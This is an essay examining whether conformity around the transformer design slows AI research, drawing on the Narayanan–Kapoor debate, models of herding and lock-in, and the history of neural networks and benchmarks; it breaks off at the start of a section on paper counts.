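# Is AI research held back by conformity? Telling a stalled paradigm from rapid progress

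## The dispute and the terms it turns on

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the part of computer science that tries to build machines that can do things that normally take human thought, such as using language, recognising images and writing programs. Its best-known products today are large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next in a document. They can then answer questions or carry out work on a computer. Nearly all of them use the same basic design, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Some observers see this convergence as conformity and think it delays better ideas. Others reply that a stalled field could not have improved as quickly as AI has.

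The dispute took its present form in 2025. That April, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. A few months later, the AI Futures Project replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The same forecasting group had produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and their abilities then rise very fast.

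### A field that may be ossifying

The first of the essay's four parts is about how quickly AI will change the economy and society, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. The other three cover the division of work between people and AI, risks, and policy. As a side question, Narayanan and Kapoor consider whether there is also a limit on how fast research methods can improve. They think there may be, mainly because of herding, which is also first on the list of "speed limits" in Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay.

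The number of new AI papers doubles in under two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not think this volume clearly translates into progress. They suggest looking instead at the turnover of central ideas, the rate at which new ones displace old ones, and they find AI's record on this measure poor. They write that throughout the field's history, researchers have crowded around popular ideas and explored unfashionable ones too little. Their example is neural networks, which most researchers neglected for decades. The transformer has now dominated for most of a decade despite well-known limitations. They also cite a study of citations by Johan Chu and James Evans, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers, and they borrow its phrase for the result, "ossification of canon". They tentatively conclude, "Perhaps this description applies to the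 current state of AI methods research."

Some of these steps are firmer than others. It is easy to accept that a field can publish more papers without making more progress. *How AI could slow scientific progress*, an essay on the same theme, gives an example from geology. Before the theory of plate tectonics, geologists attributed mountains to the cooling of the Earth, and any number of further papers based on that idea would not have achieved what plate tectonics did.

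The historical step in the argument is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor call the exploration of unfashionable ideas inadequate "in retrospect", which leaves open whether anyone could have known better at the time. The field also eventually dropped its old favourites for neural networks, which was a major turnover. Researchers may have stayed with the transformer for so long because everyone else does, or because the alternatives they tried did worse. Only the first is herding, if herding means choosing an approach because others have chosen it, beyond what one's own evidence supports.

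Narayanan and Kapoor still hedge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 follow-up, writing that the AI community "might be particularly bad at finding new paradigms" compared with other sciences. They also say that little else in their position depends on this claim. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so the effects on society would be gradual however fast methods improved. When the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 brought them new sympathisers, they told these readers that they might not have understood the thesis, whose forecast of slow change does not depend on capabilities stalling.

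They name one exception. In a footnote to the follow-up, they concede that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan (2026) repeated this condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a large machine learning conference, saying that the framework holds unless a discontinuity of that kind occurs.

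### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project considers that loop the central issue. Its members expect it to begin within two to ten years of 2025, and they call the speed of AI research their "key point of disagreement" with Narayanan and Kapoor. They respond only briefly to the herding passage, agreeing that conformity could one day hamper AI research, as it could anything else. In a footnote, they say they dislike citing the number of papers because it is too easy to game. They instead trust the work of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how fast the computing needed for a given level of performance falls, and they write that the field is advancing very quickly on those measures.

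The reply also misreads Narayanan and Kapoor as admitting that AI research looks very fast "by all metrics". In the passage it quotes, they admit only that papers are multiplying, and they go on to doubt that this amounts to progress. Both sides distrust paper counts, but they disagree about what to count instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would count displaced ideas, while the AI Futures Project counts saved computation. A field could do badly on one measure and well on the other, in which case both sides would be right about what they measured.

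Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the reply mostly didn't address what they had argued. They gave self-improvement and the speed of adoption as examples, and the exchange on herding is another.

Narayanan returned to the subject in a note of September 2026, prompted by an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's research its AI now leads. Narayanan observes that individual researchers have become more productive while collective scientific progress has slowed by most measures, and that AI could make this worse because everyone consults the same few models and their ideas grow alike. Narayanan thinks it too early to tell whether companies that rely on AI-led research will suffer for it, and concedes that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. If so, nobody can establish or refute a charge of stalled ideas during the supposed stall, whereas people can estimate efficiency now.

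### Transformers, training compute and scaling laws

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token that could come next.

In a transformer each layer does two things. One is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens available to it, and each comparison yields a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the model takes the average of the values with those weights. In symbols:

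Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are tables of all the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Suppose the text so far is "Maria put the key in her bag and later could not find the". If the earlier word "key" receives a large weight, information from it flows to the end of the sentence and makes "key" a likely next word. The other half of the layer is a small neural network that processes each position separately.

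The transformer displaced recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. According to *Primers • Transformers*, a technical reference guide, even the best of these, such as LSTMs, struggled with long sequences. A transformer processes all the positions of a training text at once, which suits modern chips. Attention makes this possible, but it also causes the transformer's best-known weakness. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

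Training consists of showing the model text, letting it predict each next token, and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) to make the true continuation more probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. A common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Older sources often count in petaflop/s-days. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* explains that one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or nearly 10²⁰ operations.

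Loss falls with training compute in a regular way, and researchers call the curve a scaling law. A simple form is

L(C) = E + a · C⁻ᵇ

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of actual training runs. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest shrinks by the same proportion each time compute grows tenfold. If b is 0.1, for instance, each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of what remains above E.

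This regularity is the usual defence of the transformer's dominance. TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026), an article in an industry newsletter, calls the transformer the reference architecture for serious AI because it has "the best scaling story", meaning that a developer who adds data and compute can count on a better model. Someone about to spend a very large sum on a single training run has good reason to prefer a design with a known scaling curve, whatever colleagues are doing. Any newcomer will struggle to overcome this preference, because a rival design has no such curve until someone funds large runs of it, and so it can be hard for an outsider to tell sound individual judgement from a closed field.

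Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that someone will find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. So even at the centre of the industry, not everyone treats the transformer as final, though Altman's bet doesn't show how hard anyone is looking for a successor.

### Paradigms and normal science

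The word "paradigm" in this debate comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn used it for the achievements, methods and standards that a community of scientists takes for granted at a given time and uses to decide which problems are worth solving and what would count as a solution. He called work inside a paradigm normal science. It consists largely of solving puzzles, such as extending the theory to new cases, measuring more exactly and settling remaining details. Scientists set aside results that do not fit. When enough of these anomalies accumulate, the field may enter a crisis, and a new paradigm may then replace the old one.

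Kuhn thought normal science was highly productive, because people who do not have to argue about foundations can push the details much further, and the details eventually expose the anomalies. A field can therefore be deep in normal science and moving fast. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about paradigm stasis, in which a field's central methods are no longer being replaced, however much the field produces.

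The verdict also depends on what counts as a paradigm, because any rate of turnover assumes a definition and there is no agreed one. Narayanan and Kapoor name the transformer, and on that reading AI has had one paradigm since about 2018. One could equally say that the paradigm is training large neural networks on large amounts of data, in which case the transformer was itself normal science and the current paradigm is older than they suggest. One could also count major changes in how developers train and use the models, and find several paradigm shifts since the transformer became dominant.

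### Four quantities

Much of the talking past one another comes from using "progress" for four different things.

| Quantity | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover of ideas | How often new central ideas displace old ones | Depends on what counts as a central idea; clear only with hindsight |
| Variety of research | How widely effort is spread over different approaches at one time | Many approaches may exist with hardly any money behind them |
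| Efficiency | How little training compute is needed for a given level of performance | Gives no information about whether the savings came from new ideas or from tuning |
| Capability | What the resulting systems can do | Rises with spending, even when methods stand still |

Turnover and variety are easy to confuse, especially when people use the word "herding." A field can keep a hundred approaches alive for decades while the same one remains dominant. If researchers instead move together from one popular approach to the next, turnover is high but there is almost no variety at any moment. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* raises a concern about variety, namely whether AI research is becoming too focused on a narrow set of ideas that suit influential companies. Narayanan and Kapoor make a claim about turnover and offer low variety as part of the explanation.

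Capability and efficiency are just as easy to confuse. AI Impacts cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold from 2012, doubling every three and a half months. At that rate, the increase took a little over five years. That growth would have produced more capable systems even if nobody had improved the methods.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI itself, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot retrace the estimate. If the estimate is right, it is strong evidence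 against a slowdown in capability, but it does not show whether researchers replaced any of the field's central ideas.

A hypothetical field shows how far the quantities can diverge. Ninety-five of its hundred research groups work on one design, T. At the start, training a T model to a loss of 2.00 takes 10²⁴ FLOP. In the first year, the groups find cleaner training data, which cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.5, a better schedule for adjusting the parameters (1.25) and a better adjustment rule (1.6). Together, these cut the compute by a factor of 3. The groups cut it by another factor of 3 in each of the next three years. After four years, reaching the same loss takes 81 times less compute, about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

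Efficiency has tripled every year. Turnover is zero because T is still the central design. Variety is unchanged, at ninety-five groups to five. Capability depends on what the groups do with the compute they save. Suppose that E is 1.5 and b is 0.1. If the groups keep using 10²⁴ FLOP, the loss falls from 2.00 to about 1.82. If they also use ten times as much compute, it falls to about 1.76, and the extra drop comes entirely from the added compute. An observer using the AI Futures Project's measure would call this field very fast, while one using Narayanan and Kapoor's would call it ossified.

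### What fast progress leaves open

Both observers could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether conformity holds the field back. Even a field that is progressing quickly might have progressed faster if it had spread its efforts more widely.

Suppose the invented field had moved some of the ninety-five groups off T to look for alternatives, and that this had slowed progress on T from a factor of 3 a year to 2.8. If the search had found nothing, the field's gain over the four years would have been about 61-fold instead of 81-fold. If it had found a new design worth a further factor of ten, the gain would have been about 615-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts the same, the search is worthwhile on average if the chance of finding such a design is above roughly 12 per cent. The field's actual 81-fold gain is no evidence about that chance, because all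 of it came from work on T. The other five groups' failure to find anything better is some evidence that the chance is low, but so small a search could easily have missed a good design.

The same gap in the evidence also weakens the critics' case. A decade spent on one design does not show that a better one existed, and spreading effort across designs might slow progress more than the example assumes. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of the field, presents AI research as a challenge to the idea that modern science needs researchers who are free to choose their own direction. On this account, AI advanced because researchers gave up some of that freedom and competed on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks capture a narrow kind of progress but give immediate feedback that everyone can read. If that is right, concentration helped drive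 AI's progress, and a more varied field might have moved more slowly.

The efficiency figures can refute the claim that AI research has stopped improving, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not make that claim. The figures are much weaker evidence against the claim that herding harms the field. Testing that would require knowing why researchers choose their approaches and what happened to the fields and ideas that did not conform.

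## Why research fields crowd onto one approach: models and past cases

A research field can settle on the wrong approach even if everyone in it is honest, well informed and trying to be right. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of how this happens, mostly without AI in mind. In the same models, crowding onto one approach is the best thing a field can do under some conditions, so they are as useful to people who defend AI's focus on the transformer as to those who criticize it.

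### Copying as a reasonable inference

The economist Abhijit Banerjee published one such model in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another the same year. Both describe an information cascade, in which people have such good reason to trust others' earlier choices that they ignore their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews later work and explains the simplest case, which is easy to adapt to researchers.

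Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a new design, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each runs a test that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. They can see what earlier researchers chose, but not their test results.

Mei goes first, with only her own test to guide her. It favours the new design, so she adopts it. Omar can work out Mei's result from her choice. If his test also favours the new design, he adopts it too. If it doesn't, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. If he adopts the design, Lena knows that Mei's test was favourable and that Omar's probably was. Even if her own test goes against the new design, she should put the chance that it is better at about 53 per cent, so she adopts it as well. Because she would have adopted it whatever her test showed, the next researcher learns nothing from her choice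 and faces the same decision. A thousand researchers may adopt the design on the basis of two tests.

If p is the accuracy of each test, the chance that the field settles on the right design is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

With p at 0.6 this comes to 63 per cent, barely better than the 60 per cent a researcher would manage by ignoring everyone else. Most of the test results went unpublished. If the first 101 researchers had published theirs, the majority of the tests would have pointed to the right design about 98 per cent of the time.

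Banerjee's version replaces the yes-or-no choice with a continuous range of options, only one of which is right. People make exactly the same choice as a predecessor because it has some chance of being right, while a slight variation has almost none.

Cascades are fragile because everyone knows how little evidence lies behind the consensus, so one new public result can overturn it. They get worse when the first person to choose is slightly better informed than the rest. If Mei's test is a little more accurate than Omar's, he follows her whatever his own result, and the whole field then depends on a single test. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which stopped junior judges from deferring to senior ones. In AI, the most prominent groups tend to be heard first, because a famous laboratory's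 choice of design is widely reported.

The cascade model fits AI research only in part. AI researchers publish many of their results, so latecomers can see how well an approach worked as well as how many people chose it, which should weaken a cascade. But researchers seldom write up designs that failed, and companies keep much of their work private. A cascade also needs all-or-nothing choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when people can adjust by small degrees, their actions usually keep revealing what they privately know. A large laboratory can reveal some of what it knows by putting 5 per cent of its staff on an alternative, but a doctoral student with one thesis to write has to choose a single approach.

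### Dividing the work

A field can put too many people on the leading approach even when all the evidence is public. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher imagines chemists choosing between two theories when the evidence favours one by 51 to 49. If each chemist follows the evidence, they all work on the same theory, and nobody finds out whether the other was right. Kitcher thinks such a field is badly run, even if its members are sensible.

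His model makes the trade-off exact. Suppose two methods, X and Y, might solve a problem. With n people working on it, a method succeeds with probability

p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. Each new worker adds less than the one before. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work.

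Take 100 researchers, and let p be 0.5 for X and 0.3 for Y. Let k be 0.05, which means that the first 14 people on a method realise half its potential, the next 14 half of what remains, and so on. The best number to put on X is then

n = [kN + ln(p₁/p₂)] / 2k

where N is the total workforce and p₁ and p₂ are the two values of p. This gives 55 people on X and 45 on Y, a nearly even split, although X is clearly the better bet.

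Researchers who only ask which method is better all choose the same one. Kitcher compares them with researchers who want to win a prize for solving the problem. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning, so these researchers find a crowded method less attractive. They switch methods until nobody can improve their chances by switching.

| People on X and Y | What produces the split | Chance that the field solves the problem |
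|---|---|---|
| 55 and 45 | A planner who wants the problem solved | 73.6% |
| 66 and 34 | Each researcher seeks the prize | 72.7% |
| 100 and 0 | Each researcher picks the better method | 49.7% |

Ambitious scientists therefore divide themselves among approaches nearly as well as a planner would. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), the philosopher Michael Strevens similarly argues that giving credit to whoever is first normally steers scientists away from oversubscribed ideas, then looks for ways this might fail. Strevens uses "herding" to mean that an approach has many more researchers than the optimum, whatever their reasons for choosing it. If researchers already favour one kind of programme, competition for credit reduces the excess but does not remove it.

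The brake on crowding depends on a winner-takes-all prize, which much of AI research doesn't have. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Bernard Koch and David Peterson, who study the sociology of science, describe a field where the safest career move is to take the method with the best benchmark score and improve it slightly. If hundreds of people can each earn a publication that way, the hundredth loses little by joining the other ninety-nine, so everyone goes to what Kitcher calls X.

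Kitcher also considers methods that achieve almost nothing until they have a critical mass of workers. Suppose X and Y each need 30 people to reach their full potential and achieve very little with the first few. If all 100 researchers are on X, each has a 0.5 per cent chance of the prize. Anyone who moves to Y alone has about a 0.1 per cent chance, so nobody moves, even though dividing the field would raise its chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent. With these numbers, six people who moved together would each have a slightly better chance than if they stayed. Kitcher's remedy is therefore a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. Someone with a new AI architecture today is in much the same position as the researcher who moves to Y alone.

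The model assumes that researchers can judge each method's chances of success and see how many people are working on it. Kitcher defends this as an idealisation of the rough judgements scientists do make. But it is a large idealisation when the method is an AI design that nobody has yet tried at scale.

### Shared results and early leads

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Zollman (2007) describes a different danger, that good communication may end a search too early. He imagines four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two optimists test it. The new treatment is better, but both get mildly discouraging results by chance. After all four share their data, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Since every estimate is now below one half, all four work on the old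 treatment, which can never reveal their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would have tested the new treatment again.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in which each member saw only two neighbours' results found the better option more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but took much longer. Among all possible networks of six people, four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one link would split the group in two.

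The benefit of isolation in Zollman's model depends on a narrow range of settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations with a much wider range in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* Zollman had given the better option a success rate of 0.501 and the other 0.5, and the benefit usually disappeared as that difference grew. It remained only when learning was very hard, with few researchers, little data per round and nearly equal options. In other settings, limited communication only slowed researchers down. Ordinary AI research, with thousands of researchers and cheap repeated experiments, seems to fall mostly outside the range where isolation helps. Tests of new architectures at the largest scale may fall inside it, because few organisations can run them and each can afford only a few.

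An approach can also pull ahead because use improves it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, each adopter picks whichever technology is best at that moment, and each adoption makes the chosen technology better for the next person. For example, technology A might be worth 10 to its first user and gain 1 with each adoption, while B is worth 8 but would gain 3. The first user picks A, so the second finds A at 11 and B still at 8, and later users keep choosing A for the same reason. After twenty adoptions A is worth 30, but B would have been worth 68 if the same twenty people had chosen it. To win over the next user, a sponsor of B must now make up a gap of 22, and the gap widens with every adoption of A.

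When adopters have different needs, chance affects which technology wins. Suppose that half start with a preference for A worth 4 points and half with an equal preference for B, that each adoption adds 1 point to the chosen technology's value, and that adopters arrive in random order. Once one technology is five adopters ahead, even people who prefer the other choose the leader, and the trailing technology gets no more users. One of them is certain to win eventually, but nobody can predict which. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

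Arthur's examples include the QWERTY keyboard, the narrow gauge of British railways, and petrol cars, which gained a decisive lead over steam cars in North America in the late 1890s. Later engineering studies suggested that a properly developed steam car might have been at least as good, though Arthur advises caution about such claims. The transformer has similar advantages. Engineers have tuned software and chips for it, new staff already know it, and each group can use the improvements that others publish.

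A cascade and a lock-in look alike from outside, but they respond differently to evidence. In a cascade, the popular approach may be no better than its rival, and one good public result can end the cascade. After lock-in, the leading approach is better for the next user, so showing that its rival had more potential won't change what researchers use unless someone funds the rival's development.

### When convergence pays

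Kitcher's formula sometimes recommends putting every researcher on the same method. In the example above, 14 people were enough to realise half of a method's potential. If it took 139 (k = 0.005), the best plan would be to put all 100 researchers on X, because the hundredth person on X would still add more than the first person on Y. The case for concentration is therefore strongest while extra work on the leading approach keeps producing gains, as the transformer's defenders think it has.

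Concentration is also right when a method needs the field's entire workforce to reach critical mass. In Kitcher's model, the best plan is then to put everyone on the better method. A company that can afford only one very large training run is in this position, since splitting the money between two designs might produce two mediocre models. The argument is weaker for small experiments, which cost little, provided that their results predict what happens at larger scale.

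A common approach has further benefits that Kitcher leaves out. Researchers who use the same tools can build on one another's code, and their results are easy to compare because less has changed between experiments. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) also show, in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, that seeking out novel approaches need not be the best way to search. They dispute an earlier argument that favoured scientists who avoid what others have tried.

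### Neural networks, 1969 to 2012

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the long neglect of neural networks as their example of harm from conformity. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort inputs into two classes. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. Neural networks were then out of favour for much of the next four decades, until a network called AlexNet won a major image recognition contest in 2012.

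Minsky and Papert's best-known point is that a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold t. Each weight must exceed t for the perceptron to output 1 when only one input is 1, and t must be at least zero for it to output 0 when both inputs are 0. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. An extra layer solves the problem, because one of its units can detect whether at least one input is 1, another can detect whether both are, and the output unit can subtract the second result from the first. The proof therefore applied only to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert also suspected that larger networks would be a dead end, but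 they had not proved it.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the field came to treat Minsky and Papert's case against neural networks as settled because a rival approach was establishing itself. That approach, symbolic AI, tried to build intelligence from explicit rules and logic. In his account, researchers at the time had read the evidence in different ways, but the story that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be hopeless helped to justify its proponents' claim on money and authority.

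Funding can also concentrate a field on one approach. Koch and Peterson describe how the American defence research agency now called DARPA gave large grants with few conditions to a small circle at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Edward Feigenbaum, a member of that circle, recalled that students of its leading figures were "in" and that the recipients helped the agency plan its programme. None of the models above quite captures this, because a few people who control the money can narrow a field even if researchers don't copy each other.

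But missing tools explain more of the delay. For the first 17 of the 43 years between *Perceptrons* and AlexNet, few researchers knew of a practical way to train networks with several layers. Then in 1986, David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error so that the weight can be adjusted. Others had found versions of it earlier, so a less hostile field might well have adopted it sooner.

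Over the next 23 years, neural networks were one of several respectable options. Yann LeCun had a working image network, LeNet, in 1989. According to Koch and Peterson, AlexNet, which appeared in 2012, had nearly the same architecture but was far larger, with 60 million adjustable parameters against about 10,000. Training such a network took fast parallel chips and many labelled images. In the late 2000s, Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics processors, developed for video games, could speed up the training of neural networks. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, appeared in 2009, after online marketplaces had made it affordable to hire many people to label them.

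Both ingredients came largely from outside neural network research, so more enthusiasm for neural networks would probably not have produced them much sooner. If researchers had adopted backpropagation in 1975, they would mainly have waited longer for the hardware, though smaller applications such as handwriting recognition might have arrived earlier. A reader commenting on the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues that, in the era of early computers, special hardware for neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. Herding and concentrated funding may well have delayed the field by years before 1986, but they explain little of the wait after that.

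Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, named this kind of delay in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks struggled for decades because they needed many multiplications at once, while ordinary processors did one operation at a time. They succeeded when graphics processors became available. Hooker worries that chips built for today's neural networks make it more expensive to try anything else. One of her examples is capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that ran poorly on existing chips.

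Her argument makes it harder to accuse researchers of herding. Researchers who drop a design because it runs ten times slower are acting on good evidence of their own. If everyone does the same, the field still ends up on one approach, through the process Arthur described, and chip makers then have even more reason to build for it.

### How benchmarks ended one consensus and built another

Koch and Peterson's history is the most detailed attempt to explain how AI research became so concentrated. They interviewed 45 people, including government programme managers, academics and company researchers, and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. Their explanation centres on benchmarks, which a funder introduced to AI because researchers could not settle their arguments.

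Commercial enthusiasm for expert systems collapsed in the 1980s. These were programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. DARPA had spent decades funding people whose progress it could not measure. In 1985 Allen Sears, one of its programme managers, proposed a contest for speech recognition. Teams would run their programs on recordings they had never seen, the team with the most accurate program would get the grant, and every team would have to explain its methods.

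The first contest, in 1987, set a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon against a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that works out which words most probably produced the sounds in a recording. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly, then decisively the following year, when five more teams took part. Benchmarks therefore first helped an unfashionable idea, by making private evidence public, which is the remedy for herding in the cascade model.

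For the next 25 years, researchers used benchmarks but continued to work on a variety of methods. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular at times, and they were about equally accurate with the data and computers then available. Reviewers still cared about qualities other than accuracy. For instance, many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data.

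This changed quickly after AlexNet. Koch and Peterson counted papers on five families of methods and found that work on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while work on the others stayed roughly level and so made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing field. Tables of accuracy scores largely replaced the plots of learning speed. Larger networks with more data reliably scored higher, and technology companies could pay for both. A senior scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance", because it guaranteed some improvement and trying for a real intellectual breakthrough did not.

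The interviews are good evidence about researchers' motives, and they agree with Kitcher's model of what happens when small improvements earn safe rewards. The paper counts are good evidence that alternative approaches made up a shrinking share of research, but neither source establishes that benchmarks caused the decline. If benchmarks alone produced monocultures, one should have appeared in the 1990s. What changed after 2012 was that researchers had a method that kept improving with scale, and they would have had reason to move to it under almost any fair system of evaluation. The counts also end in 2018, too early to show much about the transformer's position within deep learning.

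Benchmarks probably determined which advantages counted. Once accuracy became the main measure, a method got less credit for needing less data or for being understandable. In *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay for Meaningness, former AI researcher David Chapman argues that competition for scores encourages tinkering, and that a higher score is not scientific progress unless researchers know where the improvement came from. Yet it is hard to regret the arrival of benchmarks, because the same essay describes symbolic AI as a set of fascinating theories that researchers failed to test properly for decades and that turned out to be almost entirely false.

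### The transformer's own takeover

The transformer's arrival is the best historical evidence that AI research is not closed to new approaches. In 2016 recurrent networks were the standard tool for language, and Google had just rebuilt its translation service around them. The transformer appeared in June 2017 with better translation scores and a shorter training time. By the end of 2018 OpenAI had used it to build the first GPT, and Google had used it to build BERT, a model for interpreting text that other researchers quickly adopted. Within a few years only a minority of language researchers still worked on recurrent networks.

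The transformer replaced recurrent networks even though they were the established design and had received recent investment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers cannot give up a favoured approach. But the transformer was easy to adopt. It ran well on chips that laboratories already owned, used the same data and software, and won on benchmarks that everyone already followed. Researchers could also check its advantage without great expense. In Arthur's terms, recurrent networks had only a small lead in accumulated investment, and switching required little new investment.

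A successor to the transformer would have to compete with years of engineering specialised for the transformer, and bear the cost of proving itself at scale. The events of 2017 are therefore strong evidence that the field was open then, but weaker evidence that it is open now. They are also weaker evidence of openness if "the paradigm" means neural networks in general. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared LeNet with modern networks and concluded that "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level".

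### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, has become the standard defence of convergence. Sutton looks back over seventy years of AI and finds the same pattern repeatedly. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a more general method overtakes it by using much more computation. The lesson is bitter because the researchers who lost had put their own expertise into the work. In chess, massive search beat programs that relied on human knowledge of the game. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same. Speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course.

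If Sutton is right, much of the variety that critics regret losing was not worth keeping. Many of the neglected approaches were attempts to build by hand what a general method could learn, and a field that abandons them for a method that improves with more computation is learning from experience. AlexNet and the speech contests of 1987 and 1988 fit this account well.

But the lesson favours a broad type of method that includes many possible designs. It gives no reason to prefer the transformer to another general design that might use computation better. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that large language models depend heavily on text written by people, and predicted that systems that learn from their own experience would overtake them. Statistical speech recognition was unfashionable in 1987, and neural networks were out of favour in the years before 2012.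 Each could win because a few people had kept working on it while most of the field worked on other approaches, much as Kitcher recommends on the basis of his model. Sutton's history is a reason to move quickly to a method once it has been shown to scale, but not to stop searching for the next one.

### Missing cases

People tell all of these stories because of how they ended, which weakens them as evidence. Kitcher gives two examples from outside AI. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, defended continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when the physics seemed to rule it out, and they turned out to be largely right. Joseph Priestley defended the phlogiston theory of combustion long after most chemists had given it up, and he was wrong. Kitcher thinks both fields were better off for having a stubborn minority. But Priestley was already famous, and most people who hold out for a failed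 idea are forgotten.

Suppose a field neglects 200 ideas, two of which would have transformed it. Historians later write about those two, and their readers conclude that neglect does great harm. A researcher who picked one of the 200 at random would have had a 1 per cent chance of success, and might reasonably have stayed with the popular approach. We cannot learn from the neural network case how many other unpopular approaches of 1969 were rightly neglected.

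The historical record also omits ideas that would have worked but that nobody developed, so a field that missed many of them would look from the inside like one that had chosen well. Historical cases can therefore show that crowding sometimes delays a good idea and that fields sometimes escape it quickly, but not how often either happens. To learn that, one would have to track all the ideas researchers proposed at a given time, including those nobody took up.

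## What publication and citation records show

Databases of published papers come closest to a record of everything researchers tried, because they include the thousands of papers that nobody followed up as well as the few that became influential. Analysts can count the papers, sort them by topic and trace which ones cite which. The results mostly show where researchers direct their attention. Concluding that their ideas are stuck requires a further inference, which some of the best-known measures do little to support.

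### What paper counts measure

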